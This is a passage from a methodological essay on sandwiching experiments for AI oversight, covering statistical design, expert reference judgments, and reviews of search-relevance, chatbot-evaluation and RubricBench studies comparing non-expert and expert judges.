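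Suppose each person judges 20 summaries and the correlation is 0.1. The factor is then 2.9, so 200 judgments carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. If this applies to all three groups, the interval widens to between 19% and 131%. Matching 1,580 independent judgments would take about 4,580 judgments from 229 people per group. If each person judged five summaries instead, it would take about 2,210 judgments from 442 people per group. Having more people judge fewer summaries each reduces the total number of judgments, but every additional person also has to read the materials.

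Judgments of the same summary are correlated too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of this kind of clustering in tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large once he accounted for the shared passages. On another reading test, RACE-H, it increased by only 10%.

Having every arm judge the same summaries can also help, because researchers can then compare the arms summary by summary, which removes much of the noise from some summaries being harder than others. In an example from Miller, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' question scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. But an elaboration may help with some summaries and not others, so hiring more overseers cannot make up for testing only a handful of summaries. *Power Analysis and Effect Size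 in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to plan for variation among both people and items, using a pilot to estimate each.

When language models stand in for overseers, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt affect the result, which adds another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in its safety and ideology applications. A study should use several models and prompts, because collecting more verdicts from one model with one prompt does not remove this error.

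### Scoring the experts

The experts' score also needs a reference, which has to come from other experts. With four pharmacists, the researchers can score each one against the majority of the other three, then score the overseers against the same four panels and average the results. A pharmacist must not be on the panel that scores her, because her own vote would count towards the majority. Three people tossing coins will each agree with their own majority 75% of the time for this reason. These pharmacists judge without listing their defaults first.

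In the example, experts agree with each other on 88% of summaries, which is the practical ceiling for overseers. A study that used 100% as the ceiling instead would find that 75% of the gap remained after the elaboration (30 of 40 points), but 12 of those 30 points are disagreement among the experts.

An overseer can exceed the ceiling set by agreement between experts. Suppose the reference comes from one pharmacist, every summary has a correct verdict, and each pharmacist gives it 93.6% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two pharmacists will agree on about 88% of summaries, but an overseer who is always right will agree with the reference on 93.6%. The overseer's higher score would reflect a real advantage over the experts.

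Random mistakes in the reference affect the share less than they affect the scores. Under the same assumptions, overseers who score 60% and 70% are actually correct 61.5% and 72.9% of the time. The mistakes shrink every difference between groups by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the share of the gap that remains is still 64%. This does not hold if experts make the same mistakes as each other, or if the reference is wrong more often on the summaries that overseers find difficult.

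*On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a study of web search, shows how unreliable a reference can be where people disagree with it. The study covered 10,333 pages for 50 search topics. The researcher who created each topic judged its pages as the "gold" assessor. Two "bronze" assessors, a student and a professional labeller, judged the same pages after reading the researcher's description of what they wanted to know.

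On half of the topics, the researchers found 218 pages that the gold assessor had called not relevant but that both bronze assessors had called relevant and at least one had called highly relevant. The gold assessors judged these pages again and changed their judgment on 102 (46.8%). For many of the pages they now called highly relevant, they wrote, in effect, that they didn't know how they had missed them. Other cases were less clear, such as whether a page of chicken recipes counted as chicken breast recipes.

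When rejudging, the gold assessors knew that the bronze assessors had found these pages relevant, which may have persuaded some of them. They also had about 10 pages per topic to read instead of about 200. The reversal rate varied widely, from 2 in 15 pages for one assessor to 27 in 34 for another. Although the gold assessors reversed nearly half of the contested verdicts, those 102 reversals make up only about 3% of all the pages they had called not relevant on those topics. Still, the gold assessors were judging their own needs, so they had a better claim to be right about the task than a pharmacist judging for a clinic. They were not necessarily experts in the subject, so the study is better evidence about attention than about professional knowledge.

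A sandwiching study should recheck its reference judgments both where overseers agree with them and where they disagree, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the overseers' score but never lower it. Sakai and colleagues rejudged only pages that the bronze assessors had accepted and the gold assessors had not, so their result cannot show how often the gold assessors were wrong overall. A better check would mix summaries on which the overseers and the reference agree with summaries on which they disagree in either direction, and would hide the earlier verdicts from the experts.

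### When agreement rises but accuracy does not

Experts who share a false belief will agree with each other, and an elaboration can pass the belief on to the overseers. Suppose early reports led the pharmacists to believe that the drug damages the liver, but the trial found liver damage equally often in patients on placebo. Of 100 summaries, the pharmacists wrongly reject 8 for not warning prescribers that the drug damages the liver, and they judge the other 92 correctly. On the bare task, the overseers approve these 8 and agree with the pharmacists on 60 of the others, so they agree with the pharmacists on 60% of the summaries but are right about 68%.

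The elaboration tells the overseers to require the warning. They reject the 8 summaries and also correct 2 real errors, so their agreement rises to 70%, but they are now right about only 62 summaries. The remaining share of the gap is 64%, as in the main example, even though the elaboration has made the overseers' verdicts less accurate.

This argument applies only to factual requirements. If a clinic has asked for a liver warning, rejecting a summary without one is not an error, whatever the trial found. For factual requirements, the researchers can check the verdicts against evidence other than expert opinion, such as the trial data or errors they planted themselves. A study that relies only on expert opinion should describe its result as agreement with the experts.

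An average can also hide differences in individual cases. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) examines methods for correcting a model's test scores on questions it has already seen. If a method leaves the scores too high on half of the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the average looks perfect even though every score is wrong. Overseers could likewise reach 88% by outperforming the experts on page length while missing dangerous doses that experts would catch. The share of the gap remaining would be zero, but those overseers should not approve summaries alone. Comparing overseers and experts separately on each type of error would reveal the problem.

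### Reading the pattern of results

The table gives the most likely explanations for different results, assuming that the gap is clear and the length-matched text has little effect.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The elaboration closes most of the gap, the briefing little | Overseers could do the task but did not know the requirements | Whether the elaboration leaked knowledge the briefing lacked |
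| The briefing closes most of the gap, the elaboration little | Overseers lacked knowledge | Whether they understood the elaboration, and whether the facts changed how they read the task |
| Neither helps much alone, but both together do | Many errors need both texts | How to divide the credit |
| Each closes most of the gap alone, and both together add little | The texts correct the same errors | Whether the elaboration leaks facts or the facts suggest the requirements |
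| Even both together close little | The cause lies outside what the texts supplied | Attention, effort, skill, deference to the model or poor materials |

If the length-matched text itself raises the score, part of the original gap came from how carefully people worked.

The experiment does not show that the 6 points left after both texts are due to missing knowledge. Jann similarly warns that researchers often treat the unexplained part of a wage gap as discrimination, although it also includes the effects of every difference they did not measure. The 6 points could include the effects of overseers getting tired, trusting the model or needing practice that no briefing can replace.

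Sakai and colleagues' results suggest that effort and experience need a separate test. Their professional labellers spent an average of 41 seconds per page and their students 21, although both groups had read the same descriptions. The professionals agreed somewhat more with the gold assessors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison could not have separated the effects of experience and motivation anyway, because the professionals had more experience and were probably more motivated.

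A sandwiching study could separate effort from skill by randomly offering some overseers in the arm with both texts more time and a bonus for correct verdicts. If their score rose from 82% to 85%, about half of the unexplained gap would have come from effort. The experts would need the same offer, because they get tired too and their score might also rise. To test skill, overseers could practise on other trials and receive feedback before the main task. Feedback from experts would also teach their conventions, so the practice should cover only skills that do not depend on what the clinic wants, such as checking a risk figure against the trial report.

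## Results from human assessors of search results and chatbot answers

Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced a version of this problem since the 1960s. The people who judge whether a page meets a need expressed in a few words are often neither the searcher nor experts in the subject. Several of the studies below compared experts with non-experts on the same pages, and a few gave non-experts a written description of what the searcher wanted. None of the studies was a sandwiching experiment or used the five-arm design.

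Many of these studies do not measure how often a judge is right. The researchers collect two sets of verdicts, rank the same search engines by each set, and compare the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of engines in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs change places. Rankings can stay stable even when judges disagree about many individual pages. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) traces this finding to Lesk and Salton (1968), who suggested that disagreements average out over many queries and mainly concern borderline pages. A high tau is therefore weak evidence that non-experts could replace experts in a sandwiching experiment, where each verdict matters.

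### Authors, other experts and outsiders

In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three groups of judges on searches of public information from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The first group were task experts who had written the search topics, the second were task experts who had not written them, and the third had neither written the topics nor had expertise in the task. The groups agreed poorly on individual pages, but the two expert groups ranked the search engines in nearly the same order. Palotti and colleagues report the correlations, which cover 33 topics and two ways of scoring an engine.

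| Judges compared with the expert authors | Tau, by each scoring method | Pairs of engines that change places |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who were not authors | 0.96 and 0.94 | 2–3% |
| Neither experts nor authors | 0.73 and 0.66 | 14–17% |

Topic authors know their private intent, which other experts have to infer. Replacing the authors with other experts hardly changed the ranking. Replacing them with people who were neither authors nor experts changed it much more, which suggests that expertise mattered more than authorship. However, the study did not include authors without expertise. Authorship may matter little among experts because they can guess what a colleague meant, and matter more among people who cannot.

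The study does not isolate missing knowledge either. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues report in *The CSIRO Enterprise Search Test Collection* that the search tasks came from the work of CSIRO's science communicators, who deal with public information. An expert in that job knows some science and also what CSIRO considers a good page to send to a member of the public. The experts who had not written the topics probably shared this convention with those who had, while the outsiders may have known neither the convention nor the science. Either gap could explain why the correlation was so much lower for the outsiders.

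The organisers responded by giving outside judges more to read. The *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* reports that no CSIRO staff were available to judge the following year, so the participating research groups did it. Besides the email from a member of the public to CSIRO, these judges saw CSIRO's reply and links to any CSIRO pages it mentioned. The reply shows what the staff thought the person wanted, but it also answers the question, so it serves as both an elaboration and a domain briefing. Because no insiders judged that year, the organisers had no expert reference to show whether the extra material helped.

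Authorship of the query had a clearer effect in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013). Paid assessors contributed 23,530 queries from their own Google histories. Each assessor then compared two sets of ten results for their own queries and for other people's, without being told which queries were theirs. The researchers had built the pairs so that one set was better on average. In one experiment, both sets began with Google's top result, but one continued with results 12 to 20 and the other with results 42 to 50. In all five experiments of this kind, query owners preferred the better set more strongly than non-owners did.

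This design has an advantage over Bailey and colleagues', because its standard does not depend on any judge's opinion. Google's original order only has to be better on average, not for every searcher. Between 45% and 61% of the queries dropped out of each analysis, mostly because assessors did not finish their tasks, and the owners who did finish may have been unusually careful.

Chouldechova and Mease think the owners did better because of their background knowledge, but owners also know what they were looking for. For example, the owner of the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" presumably knew what the card was and whether they wanted to make a claim or choose a card, while another assessor might have known neither. Giving some of the other assessors a sentence from the owner about the purpose of the search would have helped separate the two explanations, but no group received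 one.

Other evidence suggests that owners have less of an advantage as judges. Chouldechova and Mease report that an earlier study by Voorhees found authorship made no substantial difference to how search engines compared. *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, by Wakeling, Halvey and Villa, found high agreement between people judging their own topics and others who knew less about those topics. Judges who are neither the searcher nor an expert can evidently do well on some tasks.

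Knowledge can also make a judge's interpretation more stable. In an experiment by Law and colleagues, which Chouldechova and Mease describe, some assessors chose queries from a list and others were randomly assigned the same queries. Assessors who chose their queries reported knowing more about the subjects and were less likely to change their interpretation of a query after judging pages for it. The experiment did not compare accuracy, so a stable interpretation could still have been wrong.

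### Expert descriptions of what the searcher wanted

*How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) is the closest match to the elaboration design. The researchers compared generalists with experts on specialist queries about computer programming and biomedicine. The generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings. They also disagreed about what the queries meant significantly more often than the experts did, and often seemed to give up and look for matching keywords.

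The generalists became more accurate when experts described what the searcher wanted, according to a summary of the study by Clough, Sanderson and colleagues in *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*. The summary gives no figure for the improvement, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the gap remained. The result still supports the basic idea of an elaboration arm, which is that people who do not know a field can judge work in it better once an expert has told them what to look for.

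The improvement may not have come only from task interpretation. Suppose the query is "python gil". A generalist might not know that Python is a programming language, or that the GIL is a lock that normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time. An expert could write, "The user wants to know why a Python program does not run faster with several threads." This states the searcher's need but also roughly explains what the GIL does. A briefing arm, in which judges received a definition of the GIL but nothing about the searcher, could show how much of the benefit comes from the explanation. Here the generalist misreads the query because of missing knowledge, as the inseparability objection predicts, but the description can correct the misreading without teaching much programming.

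#### The National Archives experiment

Clough and colleagues tested whether crowd workers could replace an expert in comparing two search engines for the UK National Archives. A member of the Archives' search team picked 48 popular queries, averaging 1.6 words, and wrote a one- or two-sentence description of the need behind each. Seventy-three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who all received the descriptions, judged the first ten results from each engine. One expert with history degrees and several years' experience at the Archives judged the same results.

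| Measure | Better engine | Weaker engine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at ten, expert | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Precision at ten, crowd | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Satisfaction out of 5, expert | 3.90 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Satisfaction out of 5, crowd | 4.18 | 4.08 | 0.10 |

Precision at ten is the share of the first ten results that a judge considers relevant. The workers ranked the engines in the right order but found less than half the difference that the expert did, mainly because they rated the weaker engine too generously. They were nearly as confident as the expert, rating their confidence 4.12 out of 5 against the expert's 4.25.

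The descriptions therefore did not close the whole gap. No workers judged the results without them, so they may have closed a large part of it or none. The description writer had looked at retrieved documents to work out what each query meant, which the elaboration design does not allow. An engine that returned pages about only one meaning of a query could have influenced the description.

One explanation for the remaining difference is that the workers lacked historical knowledge. Half of the queries were navigational, meaning that the searcher wanted a particular home page, and the rest asked for information. Recognising the right home page should take less knowledge of history, so missing knowledge should shrink the difference between the engines less on navigational queries. Clough and colleagues scored the engines with a measure that gives more credit for relevant pages near the top.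 The difference based on the workers' judgments was 36% of the difference based on the expert's for navigational queries and 35% for the others. Such similar shrinkage would be expected if the workers were lenient or careless on both types of query.

The scores for individual queries are more consistent with missing knowledge. For the better engine, the workers' precision scores correlated with the expert's at 0.47 on navigational queries but hardly at all on informational ones (−0.03). The workers may have lacked the knowledge to judge the informational results, or the short descriptions of those queries may have left more open to interpretation. With only 24 queries of each type and a single expert, neither pattern is strong evidence.

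Pay also differed, with the workers earning less than a dollar an hour and the expert about $34. The workers do not seem to have rushed, since they spent about three minutes on each list of ten results and the expert spent about two. But time spent is a poor measure of care, and the workers may have taken longer because they were struggling.

### Training in medicine and preparation for the task

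Palotti and colleagues compared non-experts with medical students who had little preparation for judging. Laypeople had written the health queries after seeing pictures or videos of symptoms, such as "itchy lumps skin" for scabies. Five medical students, paid 20 euros an hour, had supplied the reference judgments. Other medical students then judged pages for 44 of the queries as an unpaid class exercise. Unpaid volunteers from the researchers' laboratories, who had experience with search technology but no medical training, judged the same pages.

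The table shows how closely each group's ranking of 42 sets of search results matched the paid students' ranking. The last row is the average for 1,000 sets of random verdicts.

| Judges | Precision at ten | Mean average precision | Rank-biased precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Laypeople | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Random verdicts | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

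The three columns are different ways of scoring a search engine from the same verdicts. The students did better on the first, the laypeople on the second, and the groups tied on the third, so medical training gave no consistent advantage in this comparison.

These correlations are easy to misread. On mean average precision, the students' verdicts gave a correlation of 0.64 and random verdicts gave 0.60, probably because engines that return more of the judged pages score better on that measure regardless of the verdicts. Bailey and colleagues' correlations may have a similar floor, so 0.66 for the outsiders does not mean that they were two-thirds of the way to matching the authors.

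The unpaid students had misread the task. They tended to judge whether a page matched the query, but the researchers wanted them to judge whether it helped with the case, including whether it supported the correct diagnosis. A page about mosquito bites might be acceptable as a match for "itchy lumps skin", although it would not help a person with scabies. Judging pages this way leads to higher ratings. When the unpaid students were compared with each paid student on the same pages, their average ratings were between 0.49 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the paid students' averages were between 0.02 and 0.38.

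This is the clearest sign in these studies that people with relevant training can go wrong because of how they interpret the task. Everyone saw the same information on the screen, so if the unpaid students misread the task, it was not because they were shown less. They worked under a strict time limit and had no training with the judging system, while the laypeople had training and as much time as they wanted. Palotti and colleagues suspect that the students needed training in the task itself, but they could equally have been hurried or uninterested. The laypeople's ratings showed a similar pattern, so training and unlimited time did not prevent the problem for them.

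Researchers could test the explanation by giving half of a class one extra sentence: "Judge whether the page would help the person in the case, even if it matches the query." Both halves would have the same pay, time and medical training. If the half given the sentence matched the reference better, the difference would show the effect of stating the requirement, which the original comparison cannot show.

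The paid students did not always share a standard either. One did not count pages about differential diagnosis, which compare several conditions with similar symptoms, as even somewhat relevant, while another did. On the three queries that both judged, their average ratings were 0.01 and 0.27. The people who supplied the reference had different defaults, which a list written beforehand might have revealed.

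Palotti and colleagues found that replacing one paid student's verdicts with another's had little effect on the rankings, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, while using unpaid students or laypeople had a larger effect. The contrast is not quite fair, because only 13 of the collection's 66 queries had verdicts from two paid students, so the other 53 kept the same verdicts in both rankings. In the comparison with unpaid judges, the verdicts could change on all 44 queries.

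Assessors in the study also judged whether a patient would be able to understand each page. The resulting rankings hardly depended on who had judged, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 between groups, partly because they combined the understandability ratings with a shared set of relevance verdicts. Still, it makes sense that laypeople can judge whether a patient would understand something. Researchers running a sandwiching study could ask about several requirements separately and might find that non-experts need no help with some of them.

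### Queries without descriptions

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the relevance judgments for the 43 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019, a popular search test. The queries came from the logs of the search engine Bing and have no descriptions to tell judges what the searcher wanted. Eight academics who study search judged the passages on a four-point scale, with two judges for each query.

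Their agreement with the original judges was low, with an average overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.36 in Voorhees's study. Voorhees's topics each had a description and a narrative of about 65 words that explained what the searcher needed, which these assessors did not have. The finer grading scale seems to explain much of the low figure. When Parry and colleagues reduced the four grades to relevant and not relevant, the scale Voorhees's judges had used, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. The passages were also far shorter than Voorhees's documents, so we cannot tell from these two studies what difference the descriptions made.

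System rankings were about equally stable in the two studies, with correlations of 0.897 without descriptions and 0.890 with them. But the judges' notes on individual queries show that they sometimes had quite different searchers in mind, so the similar correlations don't establish that descriptions are unimportant.

Parry and colleagues asked each judge to write down their interpretation of the query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge imagined a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy who wanted to know how the condition would affect speech in the future. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and only wanted the connection between them, and rejected almost every passage. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both judges thought the searcher wanted the distance or travel time, but only one gave partial credit to passages about other aspects of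 the journey, such as its cost. Agreement on both queries was close to chance.

These notes resemble the lists of defaults proposed earlier, but the judges wrote them during annotation instead of fixing them beforehand, so they may partly be after-the-fact explanations of the verdicts. The judges were experts in search, not medicine, so the notes also don't show whether a speech therapist would have settled on one reading of the dysarthria query.

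Some problems came from missing knowledge. Judges from outside the United States had trouble with queries about American subjects, and "dog day afternoon meaning" was hard to interpret for anyone who did not know that Dog Day Afternoon is a film. Parry and colleagues let judges look up unfamiliar subjects with a search tool. This was a sensible way to collect good judgments, but it gave judges background knowledge as a briefing would, except that each judge had to find the information themselves, and no judges worked without the tool.

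The researchers also tried fixed narratives, which is closer to an elaboration arm. They took three queries on which agreement had been low, middling and high, wrote two narratives for each, and gave each narrative to half of the judges. Agreement within the two groups was reportedly 24% and 46% higher on the middling query than on the low-agreement one, and the researchers conclude that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity. But both queries had narratives, so the percentages show only that one query was easier than the other. Testing the effect of a narrative would require comparing agreement on the same query with and without one. In several cases, judges with different narratives agreed well anyway, and Parry and colleagues think the wording of the query mattered most.

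### Adding context to chatbot questions

People who compare chatbot answers also have to guess what the user wanted. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models and found that about three-quarters were open-ended. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking. The researchers used language models to write follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes", and gave judges up to ten of these pairs as context.

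Human judges supplied 2,700 ratings of answers from three pairs of models. Three people judged each case, and each picked the better of two answers or called a tie. Some saw only the user's question. Others also saw the context, with answers written either without it or to fit it. The researchers gave language models the same task, with five model judges per case. The table gives the average share of judges who chose the most common verdict.

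| Judges | Models compared | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Human | Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Model | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
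| Model | Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Giving only the judges context is the closest equivalent of an elaboration, because the work being judged stays the same. This raised human agreement by about 3 to 5 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The only significant gain in human agreement was nearly 9 points, for Claude and Llama, when the models had the context too. The context also changed the models' answers, so judges may have agreed more because one answer was now clearly better.

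The agreement figures overstate how much the judges agreed, because they include agreement by chance. If three people chose at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie, the most common verdict would get 63% of the votes on average. Without context, human judges were only slightly above this chance level.

The model judges gained between 8 and 11 points from the same context. All of these gains were significant, partly because the model judges covered 1,881 questions, while the human judges covered 100 for each pair. But the model judges' preferences also shifted more. When only the judges had context, the model judges changed which model they preferred in all three pairs, while the human judges did so in none. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check answers against each stated detail, so small differences count for more. A sandwiching study that uses a weaker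 model as its non-expert overseer could therefore find that an elaboration helps a lot when it would help people much less.

Context also changed the reasons judges gave. With it, human and model judges cited superficial qualities such as style and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and qualities such as relevance and correctness more often. Kinney and colleagues observed a similar pattern in generalists, who fell back on keywords when they did not understand a query. A language model sorted the reasons into the two types, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

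Part of the effect may come from the procedure. Before choosing an answer, human judges with context had to say whether each response satisfied each follow-up detail, while judges without context had no checklist. Filling in a checklist takes time and makes people read closely, even if some of the details do not matter. A control group with a checklist of routine points, such as spelling and complete sentences, would have shown how much this contributed.

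The study also had no expert judgments to use as a reference. The context described a plausible user rather than a real one, so nobody could say which answer that user should have preferred. Higher agreement therefore does not establish higher accuracy. Most of the context concerned private intent, such as a traveller's budget or the level of detail the user wanted. Experts in a sandwiching experiment have no special access to such information.

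In the coffee example, a judge who learns that the user has hypertension still has to know that caffeine can raise blood pressure to see why an answer that only praises coffee is bad. But the question about hypertension also suggests that blood pressure matters, so the context gives the judge some of the knowledge needed to use it. To separate the effects of context and knowledge, researchers could recruit real users with known medical conditions and have doctors judge which answers suit them. Non-experts would then judge the same answers with the user's details, with a short text on caffeine, with both or with neither.

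## Results from model judges given human-written rubrics

Researchers can test an elaboration far more cheaply on language models than on people. Here, a model judge replaces the non-expert overseer, and a human-written rubric replaces the elaboration. The judge chooses between two answers to an instruction, first without help and then with criteria that people wrote for that instruction. If its choices move closer to the human reference, the criteria probably contained something the judge had not checked for.

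Two differences between models and people can bias the result, in opposite directions. The first is that a model may have knowledge it does not use until prompted. To notice that a trial summary omits a dangerous fall in white blood cells, an untrained person needs both the elaboration and the briefing, but a model that learned in training that the fall is dangerous may need only the elaboration. The model's error would look like a pure misreading of the task, although the same error in a person would come partly from missing knowledge. Model judges can therefore exaggerate how much of the gap between human experts and novices an elaboration would close.

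A model may also have learned the experts' conventions. One trained on thousands of trial reports may look for the absolute risk without being told, in which case the elaboration would add nothing. The experiment would then understate how much the elaboration helps a person who has never seen a trial report. Before the experiment, researchers can test the model on the relevant facts and have it list its defaults, as they would with people.

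### The RubricBench experiment

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without human-written criteria on 1,147 pairs of answers. The pairs came from existing collections covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, detailed instructions, and safety. Each pair had a label showing which answer people preferred.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction, and a senior reviewer combined them, keeping only the criteria that had consensus. Most rubrics contain four to six yes-or-no questions. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields. They worked from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers.

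The judges then chose an answer with no rubric, a rubric they had generated, or the human-written one. The table shows how often they chose the preferred answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain over own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
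| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

The human-written rubrics beat the judges' own by 26 points on average. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 27 points, which is the figure for DeepSeek and Gemini-3-Flash.

The own-rubric condition is a useful control because a judge that writes its own criteria also works through a checklist. The extra gain from the human rubric must therefore come from its content. The control is imperfect, since the judges' own rubrics averaged about 15 items and were much longer than the human ones.

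A model judge's own rubric also resembles a list of defaults. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate, while the model-generated rubric required a correct calculation. People preferred the answer that asked for the rate. The model chose the other answer, which assumed 3% and calculated a figure. The model had a different default for handling an incomplete request, and nothing in this case suggests that it lacked financial knowledge. A user who wanted a rough figure might have agreed with its choice.

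Such differences were common. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because their matching rule rejects any criterion broader than the human version and would also reject a sensible requirement that the annotators left out.

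Generating more rubrics did not help the judges find the missing requirements. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% as the number of generated rubrics grew from 4 to 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human-written criteria.

### Separating the rubric from the judge

A judge can go wrong because the rubric is bad or because it applies a good rubric badly. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, argues that grading is auditable when others can separately check the standard, how it was applied to each answer, and the final decision. A small experiment in RubricBench allows the first two checks. Two people experienced in evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs, once with the human rubrics and once with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini judged the same pairs with both sets.

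| Judge | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

If we treat people with the human rubric as the experts and Gemini with its own rubric as the overseer, the gap is 38 points. Giving Gemini the human rubric closes 29 points, leaving 24% of the gap. When we average over the two orders of changing the rubric and the judge, the rubric accounts for 30 points and the judge for 8. The interaction is only 2 points.

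On these pairs, the standard mattered much more than how well the judge applied it. But the 30 points include the effect of any knowledge in the human criteria, and the 8 points combine knowledge, skill and care. The smaller number is also uncertain. If the scores came from independent samples of 100, the 9-point difference between people and Gemini with the human rubric would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 18.

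No one in this experiment judged without a rubric. The two people might have scored well above 61% without Gemini's criteria, which would mean the criteria made their judgments less accurate.

The main results also help separate the two sources, because they compare weaker judges with a stronger one. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 score 16 and 18 points below Gemini-3-Flash. With the human rubric, DeepSeek comes within half a point of Gemini-3-Flash, while GPT-4o-mini is still 12 points behind. DeepSeek could evidently check the requirements once it had them, but GPT-4o-mini probably lacks some of the knowledge or skill to do so.

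### Errors that remain with a human rubric

Even with the human rubrics, the judges chose the wrong answer on 15% to 27% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of failure and give an example of each.

In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer did not provide this, then chose that answer because it explained the problem better. In another, the rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge found that neither answer named an NFL quarterback and chose the one that met more of the criteria. In a third, both answers satisfied every criterion, so the judge invented another criterion to separate them. In the fourth, which concerned code for converting database queries, the judge chose a program that compiled, although the conversion itself was written only as comments.

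Missing knowledge cannot explain the first error, because the judge knew the requirement and saw that the answer failed it. The cause could be a subtler difference in interpretation, since a list of criteria does not necessarily show which failures are decisive. Overseers could make the same mistake with an elaboration. A person who knows that both measures of risk must appear might still approve a summary that omits one, if the rest is excellent. The elaboration should therefore separate grounds for rejection from preferences, as the pharmacists' lists of defaults do.

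Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each kind of failure occurred, and no judge received a domain briefing, so the remaining errors do not measure missing knowledge.

### Whether the criteria carry knowledge

The gains differ greatly between types of task. The table shows each judge's accuracy with its own rubric and then with the human one.

| Type of task | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash |
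|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 62.9% → 71.0% | 74.2% → 85.5% |
| Chat | 61.3% → 79.7% | 54.4% → 82.1% |
| Science and mathematics | 55.6% → 89.2% | 65.2% → 84.4% |
| Coding | 58.7% → 92.6% | 59.0% → 88.2% |
| Safety | 31.3% → 95.0% | 25.3% → 91.3% |

The rubrics helped both judges least on detailed instructions, where users had presumably stated most of what they wanted. We would expect this if the rubrics worked mainly by supplying unstated requirements.

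The judges gained most on safety pairs. In the published example, a user asks for fetishistic writing about a real celebrity, and one answer complies while the other refuses. The human rubric includes refusal as a criterion, which is enough to choose between the answers but conveys no technical fact. Models have had ample opportunity to learn that developers want such refusals, but the generated rubric just listed the details the user had requested. Safety pairs make up 7% of the benchmark, so they account for only about 4.6 points of Gemini-3-Flash's 27-point gain.

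The gains in science and coding are harder to interpret because a rubric can also supply knowledge the judge lacks. The annotation rules allow an expert to solve a physics problem from the instruction alone and put the solution in a criterion. A judge given "Does the answer conclude that the ball lands after 2 seconds?" would not need to know any physics. That example is invented, but some published criteria also mix requirements with facts. When a user asked for Java code to convert database queries "to handle all the cases", the human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this was impossible. That criterion requires candour but also supplies a fact that does not depend on what the client wants. The savings rubric similarly named the interest rate and compounding frequency as the missing details.

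The 27-point gain therefore includes some knowledge leakage. To estimate how much, researchers could use the test for requirements and facts to sort the criteria, then rerun the judges with only the requirements. Adding the facts back separately would provide the missing briefing arm.

### The effect of choosing hard pairs

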